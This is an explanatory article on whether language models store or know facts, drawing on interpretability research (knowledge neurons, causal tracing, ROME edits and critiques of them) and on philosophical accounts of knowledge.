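# Do Language Models Store Knowledge? What Aristotelian and Modern Accounts of Knowledge Require

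## How does a language model produce a fact?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Given the words "The capital of Canada is", a current model will almost certainly continue with "Ottawa". Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies these systems, routinely say that the model knows the capital of Canada, or that it stores the fact in its weights, the numbers set during training.

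Philosophers have usually used the word "know" more strictly. For Aristotle, the strictest kind of knowledge was understanding why something is so and that it could not be otherwise. Many modern accounts require true belief plus a further condition, such as justification. People disagree about whether language models meet any of these requirements, and their views differ partly by profession. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) surveyed 105 people, most of them philosophers or computer scientists. When asked whether language models now know anything, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes.

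### From prompt to probability

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Before a transformer processes text, a fixed procedure cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a set vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019). "The capital of Canada is" becomes five tokens. The model then assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. At this stage the vector for "is" carries no information about Canada.

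The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions: for each token it computes a mixture of information from that token and the ones before it, in proportions that depend on the context. The MLP layer (short for "multi-layer perceptron") works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix to get values for a large number of units, or neurons, applies a function that damps many of those values, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Both parts add their output to what is already there, so that at every position

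new vector = old vector + attention update + MLP update.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token, "is", into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by their sum. If the vocabulary held only "Ottawa", "Toronto" and "Paris", with scores of 9, 6 and 3, the probabilities would be about 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%. A sampling procedure picks a token and adds it to the text, and the computation runs again for the next one.

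So a vector that started as the generic entry for "is" has to become one that scores "Ottawa" highest. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how this happens by cutting connections inside GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J. They tested each model on about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly. When they stopped the last position from drawing on the subject of the sentence (here, "Canada") in the middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the predicted word fell by up to 60%. In earlier layers, cutting off the remaining tokens, which express the relation ("the capital of"), lowered it by 35–45%.

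Geva and colleagues inferred three steps from this and further interventions. First, early MLP layers add many attributes associated with the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. When they decoded the vector for "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2's 48 as though it were the final output, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Second, information about the relation meanwhile reaches the last position. Third, attention heads, the parallel components of a layer's attention part, extract the attribute that fits the relation. This third step held for about 70% of the predictions.

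*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) examines how the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, produces the capitals of 15 countries. Around layer 9, the country's name becomes detectable in the vector at the last position, mostly because two attention heads carry it there. At layer 10, the capital becomes more strongly detectable than the country. According to the paper, a late MLP layer converts the country to its capital, although one of the two heads already does part of this conversion.

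These accounts differ over which part of the model turns "Canada" into "Ottawa". Geva and colleagues say it is mainly attention heads, Lv and colleagues say it is mainly an MLP layer, and *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) found that both do this in models trained on many languages. All these studies used models that are small by current standards, so the details may not hold for larger ones. Still, it seems fairly safe to conclude that the network contains no entry reading "Ottawa is the capital of Canada". The network produces the answer in several steps that use different weights. Some researchers have nevertheless traced individual facts to a few MLP units, which they call "knowledge neurons".

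### Weights, activations and the chatbot

This process uses two kinds of numbers. Weights are the entries in the matrices, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular prompt, including the vectors at each position and the values of the MLP units. When a model isn't processing a prompt, it has weights but no activations, so anything it holds about Ottawa then is in the weights.

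An Anthropic experiment on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku shows how weights and activations work together. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They found a pattern of activations that corresponded to Texas and replaced it with a pattern for California taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The output changed to "Sacramento", although the weights stayed the same. The weights supplied the link from a state to its capital, while the activations determined which state the link applied to. Even in this example, a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin operated alongside the route through Texas. The method gives its developers a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

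A network of this kind is only the core of a product such as ChatGPT. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, insisted on distinguishing the "bare-bones" model from the system around it. The bare model only takes in a sequence of tokens and returns probabilities for the next one. To produce a conversation, engineers add one loop that samples token after token and another that alternates between the user's text and the system's replies. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the first stage of training produces a "base model" that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Further training on sample conversations, and on responses that people have ranked, then changes the model's weights to adapt it for use as an assistant.

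Many chatbots can also search the web. If a chatbot finds "Ottawa" on a web page and repeats it, we learn little about its weights, so the recall test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) rules out search. Researchers call the facts a model can produce without searching "parametric knowledge", because the weights are the model's parameters.

### What "the model knows" has meant in NLP

The usual way of measuring such knowledge goes back to Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. They took facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence), and turned each into a sentence with a blank: "Dante was born in ___." They counted a model as knowing the fact if it filled the blank correctly. The best performer was the larger version of BERT, a Google model that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it.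 Its top choice was right 74.5% of the time for one-to-one relations, such as "capital of", and 32.3% of the time over all 41 relations taken from Wikidata, a public database.

This measuring convention defines what counts as a success but leaves open what sort of state produces it. One published example shows how much a result can depend on the scoring rule. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT gave Rome and Florence the same log-probability to one decimal place, with Rome listed first. Florence is correct, so the fact counts as unknown. A different wording might have reversed the order, so Petroni and colleagues treated their scores as a lower bound on what models know. They also warned that BERT might have succeeded just by learning which names tend to occur together.

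Short questions, such as the 1,000 prompts in *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), have since largely replaced fill-in-the-blank prompts, and definitions of knowledge have multiplied. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) observed that the literature had no well-defined notion of knowledge for language models, and proposed one. They pair each correct answer with each plausible wrong one, and define the model's knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. The score can come from the output probabilities or from a small classifier trained on the model's activations. For 9% of their questions, the model failed to produce the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but the classifier ranked it above every alternative. Their definition counts this as perfect knowledge when the classifier provides the scores, while a test of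 the answers the model generates would count it as none.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026), a model "encodes" a fact if it reproduces it more than half the time in at least one context resembling its training text. It "knows" the fact only if it passes all four questions about it, which vary the phrasing and also ask for the subject given the object. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts in the test but failed to recall 25–33% when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning.

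The technical use of "knowledge" can differ greatly from the ordinary one. *KScope* (2025) classifies a model that settles on one false answer as having "consistent wrong knowledge", which in everyday English is close to a contradiction. "Know" is factive, meaning that a person can know something only if it is true, so someone can believe, but not know, that Toronto is the capital of Canada. A stipulated sense that helps researchers compare models is fine, as long as nobody takes a test score as the answer to the philosophical question.

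### Storing a fact and knowing it

That question concerns propositional knowledge, which is knowing that something is so. A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses. It can be true or false, and different sentences can express the same one, as "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "La capitale du Canada est Ottawa" do. Knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle, seems different, and the philosopher Gilbert Ryle made this contrast famous in 1949.

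A language model can clearly continue text well, but it does not follow that it knows any proposition, and if it does know one, the proposition might be about words. Shanahan argued that a model could know that "Burundi" is a likely continuation of "The country to the south of Rwanda is" without knowing where Burundi lies. The model continues "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star" in the same way, although in that case there is no fact about the world to know.

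This argument shows that a correct completion is not enough for knowledge, but not that a model does nothing more than produce completions. Millière and Buckner call it a "redescription fallacy" to reason that, because training rewarded the prediction of tokens, a trained model only predicts tokens. The Dallas experiment partly supports their view, since the network reached its prediction partly through an internal state that corresponded to Texas. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) also rejects the more sweeping reading of the 2022 paper. Shanahan describes that paper's aim as a warning about where words such as "belief" are appropriate, and finds it reasonable to speak of knowledge "encoded" in a bare model.

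Much depends on what "encoded" or "stored" means, because storing information, as a book does, is different from possessing knowledge, as a person does. Shanahan's original paper already allowed that models store knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but added that saying "Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda" would be a figure of speech. There is little doubt that models store knowledge in the encyclopedia's sense. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models from three families write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles without looking anything up. In a random sample of the claims in those articles, 68.4% were true, and for another 30.5% there was not enough evidence to decide.

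An atlas that lists Ottawa as the capital of Canada stores that information, and any reader can look it up, but we wouldn't say that the atlas knows what the capital is. Similarly, someone who speaks no French might learn to recite "La capitale du Canada est Ottawa" on cue, and so have a true sentence in memory, without any idea of what the capital of Canada is. A person who does know can also use the fact, for example to address a letter to the Canadian government or correct a friend who thinks the capital is Toronto.

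A language model is not much like an atlas either. Its weights contain no written sentence about Ottawa, and it can combine what it stores to answer a question that may never have appeared in its training text. Whether this makes it more like the person than the atlas depends on what the network's internal states do when it outputs "Ottawa", what a state must be like to count as knowledge, and what we take the knower to be. Candidates for the knower include the weights, a temporary pattern of activations, the model on its own, and a chatbot with a search engine.

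## What are "knowledge neurons"?

Knowledge neurons are units in a model's MLP layers that, according to some researchers, hold particular facts. The term comes from *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021). The broader idea behind it is that a model recalls facts from its training text through its MLP weights, which work much like a memory. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls this idea the Knowledge Neuron Thesis and rejects it. If the thesis is right, there is a definite place in the network to examine when we ask whether a model knows something.

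### MLP layers as memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that an MLP layer, with its two matrices, has almost the same form as a key-value memory, a system that compares an input with a set of keys and returns the values attached to the keys that match. Leaving out constant terms, the layer computes

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

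Here x is the vector that enters the layer, K and V are the two weight matrices, and f is a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of K is the key of one unit, and the same row of V is that unit's value. The product x · Kᵀ gives one number per key, and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its key's number. If x matches the first key with strength 3, the second with strength 1 and no others, the layer outputs 3v₁ + v₂.

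The formula is equally true of a layer with random weights, so it can't show by itself that a trained layer stores anything. To find out what the keys responded to, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys, and collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly in the wording. For example, one key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". Keys in the upper layers responded more to topics, such as television shows.

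The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of the vocabulary and compared the top word with the word that followed the text that most activated the corresponding key. The two words matched for at most 3.5% of units in the upper layers and almost none in the lower ones. The match rate by chance would be about 0.0004%, so the upper layers store some information about which word follows which pattern. But a typical input activated hundreds of units in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any of its units.

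This is decent evidence that MLP layers store patterns in text. But a pattern such as "ends with a time range", which another key matches, is not a fact about the world. The next paper moved from patterns to facts.

### Finding the neurons for one fact

Like Petroni and colleagues, Dai and colleagues represented facts as triples. Their own example was (Ireland, capital, Dublin), and (Canada, capital, Ottawa) works in the same way. They gave the smaller version of BERT a prompt such as "The capital of Canada is ___" and calculated how much each of its 36,864 MLP units contributed to the correct answer. For this they used integrated gradients, a general method for dividing up responsibility for a network's output:

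Attr(w) = w̄ · ∫₀¹ [∂P(αw̄)/∂w] dα

In this formula, w is the activation of one unit, w̄ is its normal value for this prompt, and P is the probability of the correct answer when the unit is held at a given value. The gradient ∂P/∂w is how fast P changes as w changes. As α goes from 0 to 1, the activation rises from zero to its normal value. The integral averages the gradient over this range, and multiplying by w̄ turns the average rate into a total change. For a single unit, this total is P(w̄) − P(0). If BERT gave "Ottawa" a probability of 30% with the unit set to zero and 42% with it at its normal value, the unit would score 0.12.

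A unit might score highly because of a prompt's wording, so Dai and colleagues used several phrasings of each fact, almost nine on average. For each phrasing, they selected the units that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one, then kept only the units selected for most of the phrasings. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. The researchers partly chose the range of two to five neurons that is often cited as a finding. They began by requiring a unit to appear in 70% of the phrasings, then raised or lowered that threshold until the average fell between two and five.

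Better evidence comes from changing the neurons' activations. When Dai and colleagues set a fact's neurons to zero, the probability of the correct answer fell by 29% on average, and when they doubled the activations, it rose by 31%. (These are relative changes, so a 29% fall would take a probability of 50% to about 36%.) Changing units chosen only for their high activation made almost no difference. Facts with different relations shared hardly any neurons, while two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 on average, which suggests that some neurons have more to do with the relation than with the particular fact.

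The neurons also responded differently to sentences that contained the same names. The neurons for Ireland's capital were very active when "Dublin" was hidden in the web sentence "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland". They were inactive for a sentence that mentioned Ireland and a "Dublin experience" but didn't call Dublin the capital.

Finally, Dai and colleagues tried to change facts. They subtracted the vector for the old answer from the neurons' values and added a multiple of the vector for the new one. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, and in none when they altered the same number of random neurons. So a handful of neurons had a fairly specific influence on each answer. BERT also relied on other things, since the correct answer kept about 70% of its probability without those neurons.

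### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts in whole layers instead of single neurons. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and used a method called causal tracing. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it goes like this:

1. Run the model normally and record all its activations. Over 1,000 facts that the model could complete, the correct next word (here "Seattle") had an average probability of 27.0%.
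2. Run the model again, adding random noise to the initial vectors for "Space Needle". With the subject obscured, the average probability fell to 8.5%.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one recorded activation vector, at one token and one layer, and let the computation continue from there. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" measures how much that vector matters.

Restoring a vector near the end of the computation helped, as expected, because the model's output is computed from there. More surprisingly, restoring a vector much earlier, at the last token of the subject ("Needle"), also helped. At layer 15, this recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the loss caused by the noise.

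Meng and colleagues then restored the MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single MLP output had a negligible effect, so they restored ten neighboring layers at a time. At the last token of the subject, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6. They proposed that middle MLP layers take in a vector that represents the subject and add memorized properties of it, and that attention later copies those properties to the end of the sentence.

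Dai and colleagues had found their neurons near the top of BERT, but they looked at the position of the blank, where the model has to produce the answer. Meng's team found its early effect at the subject, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Still, Meng's team had to restore ten layers at once, which suggests that even in GPT-2 XL the information builds up over several layers.

### ROME and the rank-one edit

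Causal tracing changes activations, so it doesn't directly test whether facts are stored in the weights. To test this, Meng and colleagues tried to write a new fact into the weights of one middle layer. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the layer's second matrix, W, as a memory that turns a key k into a value Wk. The key is the whole pattern of activation across the layer's units, so in this version of the thesis a fact doesn't need its own neuron.

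Suppose the aim is to make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris. ROME first computes a key, k\*, by averaging the units' activations at the end of "Space Needle" over a number of texts that end with the name. It then searches for a value, v\*, that would make the model answer "Paris" if the layer produced it, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". The last step replaces W with

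Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The vector Λ points from the layer's old output for the Space Needle to the desired one. C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys the layer usually receives. Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text. Ŵ turns k\* into v\* and, if W was already the best fit to the stored key-value pairs, fits those pairs as closely as any matrix that does so can.

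Suppose a tiny layer has two units and stores two capitals. Canada's key is (1, 0) and France's is (1, 1), so they overlap. The output is a list of three scores, for Ottawa, Paris and Rome. If W has the rows (1, −1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), Canada's key gives (1, 0, 0), which means Ottawa, and France's gives (0, 1, 0), which means Paris. Now we want Canada's key to give (0, 0, 1), which means Rome.

With these keys, C has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so C⁻¹k\* is (1, −1). The dot product of this vector with Canada's key is 1, so Λ is the new output minus the old one, (−1, 0, 1). Multiplying Λ by (1, −1) and adding the result to W gives a matrix with the rows (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). The table compares this edit with a cruder one that leaves out C.

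| Matrix | Output for Canada | Output for France |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | (1, 0, 0): Ottawa | (0, 1, 0): Paris |
| After ROME | (0, 0, 1): Rome | (0, 1, 0): Paris |
| After the cruder edit | (0, 0, 1): Rome | (−1, 1, 1): Paris and Rome tie |

The cruder edit affects France because the keys overlap. ROME avoids this because (1, −1) multiplied by France's key is zero. The edit has "rank one" because every row of the change is a multiple of (1, −1). A real layer handles far more keys than it has units, so an edit usually disturbs some other facts a little.

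To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, and inserted several thousand of them one at a time. They checked whether the false answer had become more probable than the true one, for both the original prompt and paraphrases, and whether similar subjects kept their true answers.

| Share of prompts | GPT-2 XL before | GPT-2 XL after | GPT-J before | GPT-J after |
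| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New answer beats true one, original prompt | 22.2% | 100.0% | 16.3% | 99.9% |
| New answer beats true one, paraphrases | 24.7% | 96.4% | 18.6% | 99.1% |
| True answer still beats new one, similar subjects | 78.1% | 75.4% | 83.0% | 78.9% |

Editing individual knowledge neurons in GPT-2 XL did much worse, reaching 28.7% on the original prompts. ROME's edits also affected the model's free text. After an edit saying that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model wrote that he "was known for inventing the first vaccine", but it still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as before. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, about where causal tracing had found its early effect.

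The strongest case for the thesis is that one method identifies a location in the model, and a different method then changes a chosen fact at that location. The change holds across many wordings and has little effect on similar facts.

### Where newer work puts the fact

Much of this account has held up. According to *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), there is strong evidence that MLP layers are one place where models store facts, and *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) still uses Dai and colleagues' attribution method to find neurons connected with social bias. The idea that individual neurons are the unit of storage has held up less well. For instance, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Knowledge Localization* that rephrasing a question often changes which neurons the methods identify.

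Many researchers now describe storage in terms of features, which are directions in activation space that correspond to something recognizable. A direction usually involves many neurons. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an idealized example in which a layer's first matrix combines "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into one feature, and its second matrix then adds "in San Francisco" and "opened in 1937". According to *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026), the weights still hold such associations when the features don't line up with neurons, but the associations are between directions. In that case, no single neuron would store the fact.

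Other work traces a whole circuit, the set of components that together produce an answer. In the Dallas experiment, Lindsey and colleagues found that the word "capital" activated a group of features that favor naming a capital city. These features and the ones for Texas together raised the probability of "Austin". Neither group would have been enough alone, since the first doesn't specify a state and the second doesn't specify a capital.

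Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, measured how many layers a model needs to recall a fact. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They let only certain layers process Merkel's name and gave the other layers activations from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the other layers to process the name. They then looked for a set of layers that preserved the answer but would lose it if any layer were removed.

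These sets averaged about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial vector as a step, and their layers were often not adjacent. About 80% of the facts also had a second set, usually deeper in the network, that gave the same answer. Hochman and colleagues concluded that the common view that facts are stored in specific MLP layers is "simplistic and misleading". They don't know whether models normally use the second set or only use it when an experimenter blocks the first.

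The best recent evidence for single neurons suggests that some represent entities rather than individual facts. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for "entity cells", neurons that respond consistently to one person, place or thing whatever the prompt says about it. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found a candidate for Barack Obama in one of the first layers. When they multiplied its activation by −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump barely changed. Of 200 cells, 131 had a similarly selective effect.

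They also tried the reverse. They replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", gave X the vector of an average entity, and switched on one cell. For 63.3% of the 109 questions that the model could normally answer, the beginning of a correct answer appeared among its top five predictions. When they switched on the wrong cell, this happened for only 1.8%. The effects were weaker in the six other models they tested. They also chose the strength of the activation separately for each entity, which may have inflated the result.

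Misspellings of Obama's name usually led to the same cell as the correct spelling, and "Paris" written in other languages usually led to the same cell as the English word. This suggests that the cells track more than a string of letters. But they don't always track only one thing. In the published list, Troy and Helen of Troy have the same top cell, and so do Japan and the Empire of Japan.

Yona and colleagues describe an entity cell as an access point to information spread through the rest of the network. The cell for Obama contains no particular fact about him. Removing it could still block access to facts stored elsewhere, just as removing a card from a library catalogue can make a book impossible to find.

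### From changing the answer to storing the knowledge

The argument for the Knowledge Neuron Thesis is that certain weights or activations store knowledge because changing them changes the model's answer. The experiments provide good evidence that these changes affect answers, at least in the models tested. That isn't enough to show that the knowledge is stored there, since a component can affect an answer without containing it.

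In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) argues that using integrated gradients to find stored facts confuses influence with storage. Balogh applied the method to the last MLP layer of the smallest GPT-2 and found that many of the same neurons scored highly for nearly all of 20 different facts, which is odd if each neuron stores one of them. Silencing the top 20 neurons for each prompt raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8 percentage points. The experiment covers one layer of a small model that works differently from BERT, so it doesn't overturn the original result, but it shows that a high attribution score is not enough to establish that a neuron stores a fact.

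ROME's results are harder to dismiss because the method inserts a chosen answer instead of just disrupting the old one. But Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer can hold an association, but not whether the original was stored there.

Another question is whether the weights hold knowledge or only a disposition to produce certain words after others. Someone who learned that the Space Needle was in Paris would also expect a list of Paris landmarks to include it. ROME's edits are less general. Meng and colleagues report that GPT stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

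## Does editing the weights change what a model knows?

Editing GPT-2 XL's weights with ROME can make it complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" instead of "Ottawa". Nobody can know something false, so at most such an edit could replace knowledge with a false belief. Even that would take more than a new answer to one prompt. Someone who believed that Rome was the capital of Canada would expect to find the Canadian parliament there and would give the same answer to a reworded question.

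Niu and colleagues tested ROME's edits against this kind of standard and argued that the edits fall short. They also applied Dai and colleagues' neuron search to grammar, to see whether the search finds anything specific to facts.

### Neurons for "this" and "these"

Grammar makes a useful comparison because the wrong answers are easy to define. The ungrammatical partner of "those horses" is "that horses", whereas a question about Canada's capital has many possible wrong answers. Niu and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of sentences, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", from a public test set. The pairs contained 283 combinations of a noun with "this", "that", "these" or "those". For each combination, they put the two words into all 1,000 sentences and ran the search on BERT.

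The search identified one neuron for every combination with "these" or "those", and another for 93% of combinations with "this" and 75% of combinations with "that". It didn't identify the plural neuron for any singular combination, or the singular neuron for any plural one. When Niu and colleagues set the plural neuron to zero, most singular words became more likely, and "two", "both" and "several" became less likely, although the search hadn't involved those three words. But "scattered" also became less likely, and it can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", though it appears more often with plural ones. Niu and colleagues took this as a sign that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

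The grammar neurons were in the same top layers as the fact neurons, and the search narrowed them down to similarly small groups. This weakens part of the case for the Knowledge Neuron Thesis. Because the same search finds a compact group of neurons for "Dublin" and for the choice between "this" and "these", finding such a group doesn't show that it holds a fact about the world. The group might still hold knowledge of some kind, since we say that a fluent speaker knows English grammar.

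Changing these neurons rarely changed BERT's final choice. In the set where the edits had the most effect, BERT chose the right word in 100% of cases before the edits and 94.8% afterwards. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests by Yao and colleagues (2023), in which neuron edits produced the intended answer from 1.66% of the time in GPT-J to 47.86% in T5-XL, a Google model. Niu and colleagues concluded that information is concentrated in these neurons but that the rest of the model determines the final choice. That seems right, and it is evidence against the idea that a handful of neurons holds the whole of a fact. The network as a whole could still hold the fact, because a network that stores a fact in several places would still produce the right answer after losing one of them.

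Niu and colleagues had similar doubts about causal tracing and the order it had suggested, in which MLP layers act before attention. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 XL, the MLP layers had their strongest effect around layers 30 to 35, later than attention, which peaked at about layer 25. Some individual facts also departed from the suggested order, although an average over many facts about birthplaces roughly followed it.

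### Symmetry and synonyms

ROME's edits still worked on paraphrased prompts, but these mostly reword the relation, such as "Canada's capital is" instead of "The capital of Canada is". Niu and colleagues added two stricter tests.

The first is bijective symmetry. In a bijective relation, each item on one side goes with exactly one item on the other, as countries and capitals generally do. If Rome is the capital of Canada, then the model should complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". After the edit, GPT-2 XL still completed it with "Italy". It also completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada's federalist system of government".

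The other test is whether an edit extends to synonyms. Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL so that it completed "To treat my toothache, I should see a" with "lawyer" instead of "dentist". When they replaced "toothache" with "tooth pain", or with the medical term "odontalgia", the edited model still completed the sentence with "dentist".

They then ran both tests on a larger scale. An edit passed the symmetry test if, for instance, it made "Canada" more probable than "Italy" after "Rome is the capital of". For the synonym test, they changed a person's field of work and checked whether the matching occupation changed too. If an edit changed the Greek philosopher Anaxagoras's field from philosophy to linguistics, "linguist" should be more probable than "philosopher" after "Anaxagoras is a famous".

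| Test | Facts | GPT-2 XL: edit succeeded | GPT-2 XL: passed the test | Llama 2 7B: edit succeeded | Llama 2 7B: passed the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synonym (field of work) | 568 | 99.82% | 52.35% | 100% | 58.36% |
| Symmetry (edited "Ottawa is the capital of ...") | 234 | 96.37% | 23.71% | 100% | 33.40% |
| Symmetry (edited "The capital of Canada is ...") | 703 | 99.79% | 25.17% | 100% | 33.64% |

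The low symmetry scores are hard to interpret. The edit doesn't imply that Rome has stopped being the capital of Italy, so a model that accepted Rome as the capital of both countries might still assign a higher probability to "Italy". The failure also has a mechanical explanation. ROME attaches the new answer to the activation pattern that "Canada" produces, and the prompt "Rome is the capital of" doesn't contain that word, so the edit should have almost no effect.

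The synonym test is fairer, since Anaxagoras's name is still in the prompt. But a field and an occupation aren't always equivalent. Niu and colleagues pair "aviation" with "pilot", for example, though many people who work in aviation aren't pilots. The paper also gives no scores for the unedited models. If "linguist" had beaten "philosopher" in only a few percent of cases before the edit, 52.35% would be a large effect. The toothache example tests something different, because it changes a word in the prompt, while the large test changes the word in the answer. Niu and colleagues don't report how often edits survive a change like the one from "toothache" to "tooth pain".

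ROME had similarly narrow effects on grammar. Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is". The model then made the same mistake with "The authors near the dancers", but it still used a plural verb for "The pilots near the taxi drivers". They took this as evidence that ROME changes only the association between particular words. The result does show that ROME doesn't edit the rule of grammar, which covers authors and pilots alike. But ROME's designers meant it to edit facts, not rules, and an edit to a fact is supposed to leave similar subjects alone.

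### What a failed edit shows

Niu and colleagues call the Knowledge Neuron Thesis "at best, an oversimplification". They conclude that MLP layers store complex "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Linguists can often make sense of these patterns, but the patterns don't correspond to grammatical categories or to particular facts.

They also argued from philosophy that whatever ROME manipulates reflects none of the "traditional tautologies" associated with knowledge since Aristotle. They didn't list these tautologies. They did mention substitutability *salva veritate* (swapping two expressions never changes whether a sentence is true), but as a standard for paraphrase in the grammar experiments, not as a condition on knowing. Presumably they meant the symmetry and synonym tests to stand in for a list.

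The argument seems to go like this:

1. If the edited weights had stored the knowledge that Ottawa is the capital of Canada, changing them would have changed the model's response to every equivalent statement.
2. The edit changed the response to some of these statements and not others.
3. So the weights did not store that knowledge.

The weak point is the first premise, which assumes that the edit reached whatever the model knew. Suppose a hypnotist gets a woman to answer "Rome" whenever anyone asks her for the capital of Canada, but she still sends her letters to the Canadian government to Ottawa. We would conclude that the hypnotist had probably interfered with one way of expressing what she knew, not that she had never known the capital. GPT-2 XL still linked Ottawa with Canada after the edit, as we would expect if the edit had left some of the original information in place.

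We would also expect the edit to fail if the model had only ever held separate associations between words, so the failure doesn't show which of these explanations is correct. Distinguishing between them requires tests on unedited models.

The results do weaken the opposite inference, from a successful edit to a stored fact. If an edit can change the answer to "The capital of Canada is" but leave so much else unchanged, the new answer is poor evidence that the edit replaced the model's knowledge. Niu and colleagues drew their conclusion about MLP layers. They didn't claim that models know nothing, and they recommended studying the whole circuit that produces an answer, including attention.

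### Where an edit works and where a fact is

A 2023 study by Hase and colleagues, cited by Niu and colleagues, gives a separate reason not to read too much into edits. It found that in GPT-J, the layers where causal tracing located a fact were almost no guide to which layers were best to edit with ROME. This makes more sense if we think of an edit as diverting a computation. A signal operator can send a train to the wrong city from many points along the line, and we can infer little about where the train started from where it was diverted. By the same reasoning, an edit that fails at one layer doesn't show that the layer held nothing.

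Hase and colleagues suggested that a better understanding of a model's mechanisms may not always help people change its behavior. Niu and colleagues disagreed. They thought existing methods failed because they were limited to MLP layers, and that a fuller account of the mechanisms would make real editing possible.

Chen and colleagues measured how much the neurons linked to a fact change when the fact is phrased differently. For each fact, they collected the neurons found for every phrasing and calculated what share appeared for more than one. If three phrasings led to ten different neurons, and two of those appeared at least twice, the score would be 0.2. They called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a threshold. Under all three search methods, 42% of facts were inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in Llama 2 7B and 77% in Llama 3 8B.

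These percentages depend on the chosen threshold. But even the "consistent" facts in Llama 3 had an average score of only 0.16 with Dai and colleagues' method, compared with 0.03 for the rest.

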